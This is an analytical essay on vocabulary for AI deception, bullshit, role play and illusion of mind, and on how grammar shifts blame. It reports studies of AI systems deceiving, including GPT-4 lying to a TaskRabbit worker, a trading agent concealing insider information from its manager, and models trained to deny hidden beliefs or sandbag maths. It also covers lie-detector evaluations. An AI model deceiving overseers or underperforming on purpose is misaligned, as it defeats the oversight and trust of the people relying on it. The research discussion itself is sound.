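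An anecdote about GPT-4 has similar problems. In a safety test, the model told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, and so persuaded the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. Park and colleagues list this as strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf, and that the prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model needed to lie.

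They hold that a deceiver must mislead another agent with false information while "privately maintaining an accurate representation of the true state of affairs". When an experiment cannot establish both, they ask researchers to be careful with words such as "deceive". They do not claim that models can't deceive, and they accept that AI capabilities, unlike those of chimps, are growing fast.

Requiring an accurate private representation seems right, because without it nothing separates deception from error, but requiring false information is too narrow. Starace and colleagues describe a game character that two of them built to steer players, also language models, away from their goals. In 95.8% of cases the character misled them through true statements and selective framing, so a test for false statements alone would miss nearly all of the deception.

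### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, goes further than Summerfield and colleagues by asking what produced the false statement. Imagine a program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether to trade on insider information and the other to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. A researcher who reads only the transcripts would call those cases deceit, although the program doesn't select its outputs for their effect on anyone.

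Shkolnikov describes four inferences that go wrong in this way.

| Inference | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model says it made a choice earlier, so it had made one. | The choice may arise only when someone asks about it. |
| The model gave a false answer, so it preferred that answer. | Models usually pick words partly at random, so an answer they rank low sometimes comes out. |
| The model preferred a false answer, so it preferred to mislead. | It may simply be wrong. |
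| The model misled someone to gain an advantage, so the strategy was its own. | The prompt or the training text may have supplied the strategy. |

He tested these points on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, two models that anyone can download. In one experiment he told them to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so the runs could not contain different secret choices. Yet when he asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When he wrote a secret choice into the conversation beforehand, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A chatbot's answer "yes, I meant to mislead you" is therefore weak evidence about what happened several messages earlier.

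He argues that Park and colleagues' definition works for sorting risks but is too coarse for explaining behaviour. A model that repeats a misconception and a poker program that bluffs both produce false beliefs, but only the bluff depends on fooling someone.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, which would be conditioned deception. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's state of mind. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it is probably following a habit rather than trying to change what the owner thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably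 closer to conditioned deception than to tactical deception.

Shkolnikov ran a version of the sceptical-owner test. The prompt cast the model as Alpha, an automated trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether inside information was involved. In some runs Shkolnikov told the model that Amy already knew about the tip, and in others that she knew only what Alpha reported. Alpha's report had no effect on its gains in either case.

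When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, as one would expect if misleading her was part of the reason for the answer. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For positively framed questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and for negatively framed ones it was only 8 points and 1 point.

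A further test suggests that much of the strategy comes from the prompt. Shkolnikov compared giving the models only a motive for concealing the tip with also telling them how to conceal it. The added instructions raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 points in Qwen. He concludes that no experiment he knows of shows a model with a deceptive objective of its own.

This last requirement is too strong for most purposes. People also learn to lie from others, and a shop assistant who reads out a sales script they know is false deceives the customer even if a manager wrote it. Where the strategy came from helps us decide who else is to blame and how to fix the problem, but it doesn't settle whether the system deceived anyone.

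### Plain error and role play

A false statement from a system may be a mistake, which is a simpler explanation than deception. Language models often say false things that nothing in their data or behaviour contradicts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) therefore looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are false statements that contradict something the model believes. It does not assess intent. The paper accepts several kinds of evidence of belief. The truth may appear in the conversation, such as in a database search result. The model may state the truth as soon as the tester removes an incentive to say otherwise. Or the model may have been trained on a task it could not do well without learning the fact.

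For the sales chatbot, the database search is the easiest thing to check. If the log shows that the chatbot looked up the offer, received a date next month and then wrote "tonight", ignorance is not a plausible explanation. A random slip is still plausible, so the tester needs to check many conversations.

Comparing a system that lies with one that is merely wrong can also help. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained one small model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared and another to give only the wrong answers. Both produced the same false sentences, but a measure of the complexity of the model's internal activity was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the model that also gave correct answers. The design is better than the evidence so far, because the models were versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and the one trained to give only wrong answers may still have held some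 of the right ones from its original training.

Role play is harder to rule out, because testers often get false statements by putting the model in a fictional scene. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a dishonest character is trying to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to write fiction. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Summerfield and colleagues add that many alarming experiments give a model two conflicting instructions and report that it sometimes follows the worse one. The same behaviour would not cause alarm if the instructions concerned something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

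These objections are strong against laboratory scenarios in which the model could mislead only a character in the prompt, but weaker when a real customer is involved. If a system prompt tells a chatbot to play a pushy salesman and the chatbot invents a deadline, role play explains where the falsehood came from, but the customer didn't agree to the role play. The explanation also suggests that whoever wrote the prompt is partly responsible.

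### Thirteen models that deny what their reasoning states

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build models that meet the critics' standard. Their starting point was that many models trained to lie may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it or learned the sentence as a reflex. They found little evidence, in seven existing families of such models, that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

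They therefore trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. All of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind of model acts on the belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses the feminine ending in "je suis allée". When asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. Another kind does badly on purpose at maths questions in English.

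To build each model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected answers to about 2,000 questions, and trained the model on these answers with the prompt removed. They threw out any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Training on written reasoning might only teach a model to recite it, so they then tested the models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but was not mentioned. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

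The researchers then tested whether four lie detectors could catch the denials. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity during its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
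| Probe that reads it when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The remaining detector was another language model that read both the reasoning and the answer. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected these models for beliefs that show up in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. Showing that a model privately believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can study only lies that they have some way to detect.

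The experiment comes close to the standard set by Summerfield and colleagues. The information that drives the translation also contradicts the denial, which is good evidence that the model holds that information and doesn't just recite it. But the accurate representation is of the model's own state, not of the world, since the user may not be a woman. The experiment's definition of lying requires only that the model say something it believes to be false, so the results don't show whether the model was trying to make anyone believe it. Because the researchers introduced the behaviour, the experiment shows that a model can lie in this sense, but not that ordinary chatbots do.

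Someone writing about a commercial chatbot will usually have much less evidence than this, and can choose a description that fits the evidence they have. The sales example gives four cases.

| What the evidence shows | A fair description |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gave one customer a false end date. | The chatbot got the date wrong. |
| It often gives false end dates, always early ones, and they increase sales. | The chatbot systematically misleads customers, which is deception as Park and colleagues define it. |
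| The correct date was in its data or its written reasoning each time. | The chatbot gives customers false dates although it has the right one. |
| It also stops doing so when the sale is certain or the customer already knows the date. | The chatbot deceives customers, in a functional sense that implies nothing about feelings or moral blame. |

### Bullshit, and whose indifference it is

Suppose the sales chatbot outputs "the offer ends tonight" every day of the year, including the one day when it is true. Nothing suggests that it is hiding the real end date, because its output is the same whatever that date is.

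The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech of this kind bullshit. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it works. *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that this describes large language models better than "lying" or "hallucination" does, because their makers designed them to produce convincing text and not to convey truths. The paper distinguishes soft bullshit, which is speech without concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also tries to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. It argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions.

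Bullshit and deception can overlap. The chatbot with the permanent deadline would say that the offer ends tonight whatever the date, so it doesn't believe the claim in Ward's sense. If it makes the claim to get the sale, and the customer believes it, the chatbot can meet all three of his conditions. This would not be deception under the traditional definition, because the chatbot doesn't believe that the claim is false either, but it could be under Thomas Carson's looser version.

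In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure this indifference. They compare a model's belief in a statement, inferred from the model's own probabilities, with whether it asserts the statement. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. A model that always asserts what it believes scores close to 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its assertions depend on its beliefs just as strongly in the opposite direction. A model whose assertions are unrelated to its beliefs scores close to 1. They found that training on human feedback made models more indifferent by this measure. The index is only as accurate as the estimate of the model's beliefs, which Cooney and colleagues found hard to verify.

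"Bullshit" is too sweeping a description of everything that language models write. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, and many chatbots look facts up before they reply. In Shkolnikov's tests, models that had just read an equipment log mostly preferred the true answer when asked about it. To that extent, the facts affect what models write. The word fits better for particular habits, such as praising every essay regardless of quality.

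"Indifferent" also normally describes a person's attitude. Unless a model has attitudes, calling it indifferent can only mean that its output doesn't vary with the truth. People can be indifferent in the ordinary sense, like the student Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider, who hands in a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is accurate. A developer who rewards convincing answers and never checks them is indifferent in the same way, as is a shop that puts the chatbot online without reading what it tells customers. "The chatbot bullshits" omits these people. A writer can include them with a sentence such as "The company trained the chatbot to close sales and never checked whether its deadlines were real", which a reader can verify without a theory of machine minds.

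## When to say illusion, performance or role play

A writer who calls a chatbot's "I missed you" an illusion of longing describes a misleading appearance without accusing anyone of intending to mislead. The word is useful because outsiders often don't know what the developer intended. But readers can't tell from it whether the user believed the message or whether someone chose the message for its effect, so a writer who knows these things has to add them.

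### An appearance that outlasts its explanation

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at each end. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it, even after you measure them. Bownds (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses this illusion to show that people can't help seeing a difference they know isn't there.

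A user may know that a companion app sends "I missed you" after seven days without a login and still feel missed, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. This user has a misleading impression but no false belief, so neither the intent-based nor the effect-based definition of deception applies. If the user concludes that the app really missed them, "illusion" is too weak, because the user now has a false belief.

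Many people have more than an impression that AI systems are conscious. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) cites a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 people in the US, in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. "Some degree" could cover anything from a faint suspicion to a firm conviction, but both are beliefs about the system.

We call the Müller-Lyer effect an illusion because we can measure the lines with a ruler and find that they are equal. We can also check a server log to see whether a chatbot's typing dots match what the system is doing, but we have no comparable way to check whether its affection is real.

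### Stage magic

In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) asks whether people could describe and criticise such technology without the word "deception". He starts from a 1993 paper in which Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked at Apple, compared interface design with stage magic. Tognazzini describes a magic show as having two realities. The magician knows about the hidden pocket and the sleight of hand, while the audience sees a coin vanish.

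Tognazzini's ethical rule was that a magician may play a character with supernatural powers but must not claim to have them after the show. Likewise, a designer may create a warm character so long as nobody claims that the computer is warm. By this rule, a companion app could be affectionate in the chat, but its advertisements could not promise a companion who really cares. Coeckelbergh finds the rule attractive but thinks companies often break it. He writes that researchers may happily show their tricks in the laboratory, whereas companies intentionally hide the tricks in the robots they sell.

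Coeckelbergh's own proposal drops the idea of two realities. When someone keeps a robot as a companion, the designer performs by writing code, the robot by moving and speaking, and the user by treating it as company. The firm that wants the user's data performs too. All of these performances really happen, and he objects that calling the situation a deception by the designer ignores everyone else's part. A user who answers "I missed you too" helps create the performance, as an audience volunteer helps a magician perform a trick.

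Coeckelbergh still sees many ethical questions in these performances. He asks whether it is good for young children to take part in a story of companionship with a robot, or for elderly people with limited cognitive abilities to take part in a performance of care. He holds designers responsible for the characters and plots they make possible, and thinks they should work through worst-case scenarios before release. Users share the responsibility because they co-write the story, although neither side fully controls the result. Machines bear no responsibility, in his view, because they can react but can't respond. He also asks who has the power to stage performances for other people, which concerns companies more than robots.

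This approach lets a critic object to a companion app because its user has stopped seeing friends, without first proving anything about emotions. It works less well when the user doesn't know there is a show. Coeckelbergh writes that we "generally know and accept that there is a show", which is true of a volunteer at a magic show. But a person who takes the app's affection as sincere hasn't agreed to a performance, so it seems unfair to make them share responsibility for it. Even a user who knowingly enjoys the fiction has a complaint if they don't know that the company sells the transcripts, much as a volunteer would if the magician borrowed their watch and kept it.

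Coeckelbergh also concedes that a failed performance is a problem if someone claimed that the machine has emotions. To decide whether that claim was false, a critic has to ask about the machine itself, which is the kind of question Coeckelbergh's approach was meant to avoid.

### Role play, fiction and suspended disbelief

"Role play" describes what the software does. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the system prompt, which describes a character for the model to play. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had professed love for them. The paper attributes this to the many love triangles in novels and screenplays, which lead the model to play the rejected lover when a conversation drifts towards one.

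The model resembles an improviser more than an actor with a script. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If the player asks the chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. It never chose an object, just as the models that Shkolnikov told to choose an option secretly never chose one. According to the paper, many characters likewise remain possible for the model, and each exchange narrows the range.

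*Role play with large language models* (2023) concludes that it is role play "all the way down", with no true voice underneath, and that a chatbot therefore can't literally deceive anyone or make an honest mistake. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup names France, the 2018 winners, as world champions, it is playing a knowledgeable person from before Argentina's win. According to a footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), this framing appeals to writers because it lets them use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

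The term "role play" has limits. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, which have learned from text but not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Companies now train their products heavily towards one stable personality, which makes it harder to distinguish the system from the character it plays. They also grant that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot".

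Fictionalism is a view about what users do. A reader who cries over a character in a novel knows that the character never lived. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue that people treat artificial agents similarly, by engaging in an elaborate make-believe in which the agent has a life of its own. They focus especially on what people imagine these agents are doing when no one is looking. "I missed you" fits this account well because it prompts the user to imagine how the app spent the week.

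Chatbots make unusual fictional characters. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts's later study notes that they are interactive, have no author in the traditional sense, and mix the real world with the imaginary one. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory arrives at fictionalism through a puzzle about language. Widely accepted theories imply that a chatbot's output should be meaningless, because nobody produced it in order to communicate, yet people learn things from it.

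Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the comparison with fiction offers insight but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. One reason to agree is that people take these characters' advice, which can have real consequences, as when someone stops taking a medicine because a fictional friend suggested it.

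Willing suspension of disbelief is an attitude that can come and go. Aylett, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Conversational Agents*, discuss it in connection with AMPER, a project to build an app in which an animated storyteller helps people with Alzheimer's disease reminisce with their carers. They point out that nobody thinks an adult has deceived a child by giving them a soft toy that the child then talks to. They also cite Herbert Clark's work, which treats social robots as depictions of social agents, just as a figure on a cinema screen depicts a person. They think the setting matters, because asking an actor to perform in a play is different from asking the actor to pose as a close friend at a real party.

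Standard questionnaires about trust in computers cover things like dependability and security. Aylett and colleagues observe that these leave out the possibility that users are pretending, and suggest adding it. Someone who reports trusting the storyteller might believe it understands them, or might trust it the way they would trust a good novelist. Aylett and colleagues are right to raise this question, but their paper is a short discussion of a design and doesn't measure what users with dementia believe.

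### When the user isn't pretending

Fictionalism and suspension of disbelief both apply only if the user knows that the affection is make-believe. The role-play account can be true of the software whatever the user knows, but it reassures us about the user only if the user knows the affection is make-believe. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a naive or vulnerable user who comes to see a chatbot as having humanlike desires is open to "all sorts of emotional manipulation".

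People who pretend usually keep track of what is real. A child who feeds a doll with an empty spoon doesn't worry that the doll will starve, whereas the care-home residents in Sharkey and Sharkey's example gave up their own beds for their dolls. An investigator can look for the same difference among users of a companion app. A user who types "I hope you weren't lonely" may be playing along, but one who cancels a holiday so that the app won't be lonely is not.

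Children know how to pretend, and with a soft toy they supply both voices. But a chatbot replies with lines the child didn't invent, and the child may reasonably take this as a sign that the game has become real. A user with dementia may know in the morning that the system is a pretence and forget by the afternoon, so consent at the start of a project can't show that the user is pretending a month later. Aylett and colleagues say that designers should absolutely take such users' vulnerability into account. As precautions, they give their storyteller no invented past and don't offer it as a companion. The first precaution has a drawback, since earlier research they cite found that a backstory made users engage more with an agent.

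Over long use, anyone can stop treating the interaction as pretence. Aylett and colleagues expect that users may shift between belief and pretence over time, though they have no data on how often. A person who at first simply enjoyed a character may start to make plans around it after a year of daily conversations. A notice shown once at registration won't detect this change. Some users also accept that the app is software but still believe it is loyal.

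Hidden commercial aims cause a different problem, because the user may know perfectly well that the affection is fictional without knowing what the fiction is for. Ferrario and colleagues note that companies can have an incentive to add humanlike cues to keep users engaged, while the harms fall on users and institutions. If a companion character sulks until the user buys a subscription, the company is using a story about friendship that the user agreed to as a sales technique. "Role play" would accurately describe the character's sulking, but it would be a poor description of the company's conduct.

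### "Hallucination" and "mirage"

When a chatbot invents a court case or a journal article, engineers and journalists usually say that it hallucinated. *What are AI hallucinations?* (Furze, 2026) describes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to the word. To hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, and language models don't perceive, so the word wrongly implies that they have inner experience. Bender and her collaborators prefer "undesirable output". They add that the system produces true and false text in the same way, so the difference between a right answer and an invented one exists only for the reader.

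The point about perception is sound for a model that only processes text, but the claim that nothing on the system's side separates true from false output goes too far. Cooney and colleagues' trained models wrote one thing in their reasoning and denied it in their answers. That is a difference inside the system, even though the same process generated both passages.

In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth also thinks "hallucinate" implies a capacity for experience. If people must borrow a human term, he recommends "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it, because confabulation is mainly something people do, not something they experience. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that "hallucination" suggests ChatGPT tried to represent the world and failed on this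 occasion, when in their view it never tries.

Anna Mills, a college writing instructor, and Nate Angell propose "mirage" as an alternative to "hallucination" in their 2025 paper *Are We Tripping?* According to the University of Sussex's *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud* (2024), Mills had asked ChatGPT for alternatives, and "data mirage" was among the replies. On a hot day, air near the ground bends light from the sky, and a driver sees what looks like water on the road. The light is real and the driver's eyes are healthy, so the mistake lies in concluding that the road is wet. The Tech Humanist Show, which interviewed Mills and Angell, describes the metaphor as a way to encourage critical thinking and avoid making the technology seem almost sentient.

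The mirage comparison fits the way people discover invented references, since a citation looks real until someone goes to the library and finds nothing there. But it fits the cause badly, because nobody makes a mirage, whereas a company trains a chatbot and decides how confident its answers should sound. An invented court case is also false whoever reads it, so the error isn't only in the reader's perception. Nor does the word reliably stop people from describing the system as the one who acts. In an interview with information labs, Angell himself spoke of "when an AI mirages".

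### Faces in clouds

Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful pattern, most often a face, in something random. Seth gives the example of Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun, and credits the writer Adam Becker with applying the idea to people who see consciousness in AI. Freire and colleagues propose the more specific term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a humanlike mind on the basis of language that resembles the products of human thought, even when the language isn't sufficient evidence for the capacities in question. Coherence, emotional expression and the word "I" can prompt people to perceive a mind, just as two dots and a line can prompt them to see a face.

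Seth's comparison of language models with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, gives the idea some support. The systems are rather similar inside, but he knows of nobody who has claimed that AlphaFold is conscious. If people were responding to what the systems are, we would expect some of them to wonder whether AlphaFold is conscious too. This doesn't show that people who think language models are conscious are wrong, since ability with language might itself be relevant evidence.

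Freire and colleagues place any error in the observer, whose impression is stronger than the evidence supports. They add that not every psychological attribution to an artificial system is mistaken. The term is therefore more careful than it sounds, because it means that the evidence is too weak to support the impression, not that no mind exists. Most readers will miss this distinction because the term suggests seeing a face in a cloud, where everyone knows there is no face.

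The analogy also fits designed behaviour poorly. If the baker had piped two eyes and a smile onto the bun, a customer who saw a face would be looking at a picture of one, which isn't pareidolia. Similarly, a company that writes "I missed you" into its app has deliberately created the appearance of feeling. "Linguistic pareidolia" is a much better description of a user finding a personality in plain answers about tax law.

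A face seen in a cloud also tends to disappear on closer inspection. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of a speaker quickly disappears in a conversation with ELIZA but survives with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that consistency wouldn't justify treating the model as a speaker anyway, since a better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. That is fair, but an impression that survives hours of testing is at least different from one that disappears after two questions.

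The terms place the error as follows.

| Term | Where it places the error | What a writer using it may need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | In the system, as if it had perceived something | That nobody has shown any perceiving |
| Confabulation | In the system, which makes something up | Who released it without a check on its facts |
| Undesirable output | In the text, judged by what people wanted from it | Whether the text was false or merely unwelcome |
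| Mirage | In the reader, who takes a convincing text as fact | Who made the text convincing |
| Linguistic pareidolia | In the reader, who sees a mind on too little evidence | Who put the humanlike cues there |

For an ordinary factual mistake, none of these terms improves much on "the chatbot cited a case that does not exist".

### Whether "illusion of mind" denies the mind

Describing the Müller-Lyer effect as the illusion that one line is longer implies that it isn't longer. Likewise, writing that "the chatbot creates an illusion of caring" implies that the chatbot doesn't care. A writer who uses this phrase takes a side on a question about machine minds that many researchers consider open, even though the phrase sounds cautious because it contains no accusation.

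One reading of "illusion" avoids this. A lamp behind a curtain can create the illusion of daylight even if it is day outside, because the light people see comes from the lamp. In the same sense, if a timer triggers "I missed you" after seven days, the message is an illusion of longing whatever else is true of the system, since the code shows that no longing produced it. This use of the word depends on knowing what produced the message. When the sentence comes from a trained model and nobody can trace why, a writer can't claim to know that something other than longing produced it.

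Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has made the strongest claims for the word "illusion". In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) defined "seemingly conscious AI" as a system that has all the hallmarks of a conscious being but is blank inside. He listed the features it would need, including fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of experience and the freedom to set its own goals. He expected it to be possible within a few years, and worried that people would believe in "the illusion of AIs as conscious entities" strongly enough to campaign for AI rights.

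The essay calls the debate about whether AI is actually conscious a distraction for now, yet it defines the systems it covers as not conscious. A reader who accepts the term as a neutral label for humanlike chatbots also accepts that those chatbots are not conscious.

Suleyman also wrote that seemingly conscious AI will arise only if someone engineers it, not by accident. On this view, "illusion" does imply that someone created it deliberately. But in IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, Rossi warns that the illusion of personhood can emerge unintentionally. A company may add natural language, memory and empathy separately because each is useful, but together they may make the system seem conscious. GPT-4o's sycophancy makes Rossi's view plausible, since OpenAI said it came from changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

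Suleyman's remedy, in a passage that Willison quoted on his blog, is AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and doesn't claim feelings such as guilt or jealousy. This advice doesn't depend on his view of consciousness, because a developer with no good grounds for believing that an app misses people already has a reason to remove "I missed you".

Seth agrees with Suleyman about much of the danger but states his own view more tentatively. He thinks consciousness is more likely a property of living things than of computation. In one argument, he questions the thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. Some neurons apparently fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too. This undermines the thought experiment but doesn't rule out consciousness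 in a quite different machine. Seth writes only that the computational view "may be" wrong, and his usual phrase, "conscious-seeming", describes how a system strikes people without adding that it lacks consciousness.

Others do not take a side. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, says that AI systems might be as richly conscious as humans within five to thirty years, that such claims might instead be profoundly mistaken, and that experts do not know which is right. Anthropic also expresses uncertainty in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, quotes the company as "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Anthropic considers the question serious enough to justify caution.

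That essay, from September 2026, attacks Anthropic's position. It says, without the hedges of the year before, that AIs are not conscious, and calls them "internally hollow". Suleyman's best argument is that "The ambiguity is designed in." Because Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, he argues, we should expect Claude to express uncertainty about its own moral status, so its doing so is no evidence of an inner life.

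This is correct but incomplete, because it also applies to the products he would prefer. A model that a company has trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any. Users learn little from either a claim or a denial of feelings, and a fair description would report both as designed behaviour.

The dispute has continued through the autumn. In October, Anthropic changed its usage policy to prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. In early November, *זה יהיה חסר אחריות* ("It would be irresponsible", 2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reported that Suleyman had called for developers to stop training if a model showed signs that it could feel or suffer. On 1 December, TechSpot reported that he had called efforts to protect model welfare "completely misguided" and ruled them out at Microsoft for as long as he is there. He argued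 that telling a model in training that people will look after its feelings makes it extremely difficult to control. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) points out that this is an objection to a training choice, not a finding about what Claude experiences.

The call to stop training at the first signs of feeling is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's remark in the December report that it is "an objective fact" that a matrix multiplication has no pain network, because there would be no signs to watch for if the arithmetic ruled out suffering. If signs are possible, the question is open, at least for future systems, and someone has to say what would count as a sign when companies train models to talk about their feelings in a particular way.

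A writer who doesn't want to join this dispute can use "appearance" or "impression" instead of "illusion". Seth's 2025 paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* refers to systems that give a powerful "appearance of being conscious", which would be accurate whether or not they are. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* includes a warning that language models may give an impenetrable impression of understanding "regardless of whether they do", which makes clear that the claim is only about the impression. Similarly, a writer who would have to defend "the app gives users the illusion that it missed them" can avoid this by replacing "illusion" with "impression".

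A company that uses neutral wording for typing dots, such as "an appearance of typing", is being evasive, because it can check whether anyone is typing. The accurate phrase is "a false impression that someone is typing".

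## How the wording of a sentence shifts blame

In early January 2026, many news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors. The newsletter User Mag collected the headlines, including one from Reuters that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to". But xAI had not apologised. A user had asked the chatbot for the apology, and the company had said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) then reported that X, the social network where the images appeared, had officially responded by blaming the users who prompted Grok to make them.

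Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that Grok cannot apologise, because it has no sense of what is happening. Whether or not that is true, headlines saying that Grok apologised were misleading, because readers would probably assume that a responsible party had admitted fault, and nobody at xAI had.

### Why the subject of an active verb looks like an agent

Linguists have long argued that the subject of a verb with an object, such as "the boy" in "the boy broke the window", tends to suggest someone who is aware, acts on purpose and causes what happens. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a dinner accident. Some participants read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" as she reached for a napkin, while others read that "the candle toppled"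 as she reached for the napkin. The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage, and a later study replicated the result.

English also lets a thing replace a person as the subject of a sentence. A writer can say that doctors saved lives by using a scanning program, or that the program saved lives by enabling doctors to spot cancer early. Earlier studies found that similar wording led people to assign more responsibility to radon gas and to obesity. Freire and colleagues give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", in which the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. They suggest that grammar may strengthen anthropomorphism without causing it.

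When people read that a key opened a door, they don't think the key planned to open it. Grammar probably influences readers more when they are unsure what the subject of a sentence can do, as many are with chatbots.

### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor tested the effect on 122 students at the University of South Carolina. Each read a story in which Dr. A.I., a chatbot from the company Health A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the "agent" version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the "instrument" version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then used a scale from 1 to 100 to rate how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and to rate their own experience with AI.

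Less experienced students held the AI more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction between wording and experience). Petersen and Almor also report that students assigned less responsibility to the company in the agent version, especially if they were more experienced. They conclude that such wording can lead even experienced people not to hold companies accountable.

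The average ratings give little support to this conclusion.

| Who was responsible | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The company's average blame rating was slightly higher in the agent version, although the statistical model estimated less blame for the company there. Petersen and Almor warn that averages are not very informative here because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 or 100, and they chose a model suited to such data. But the company's median was also slightly higher, at 72 against 71. When a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its estimate for wording alone may apply only to people at one level of experience, so it need not match the overall pattern. The finding about the company needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

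Experience was associated with a much larger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average of 59.6 and the most experienced quarter 33.8. However, few students had much experience, since the median self-rating was 10 out of 100.

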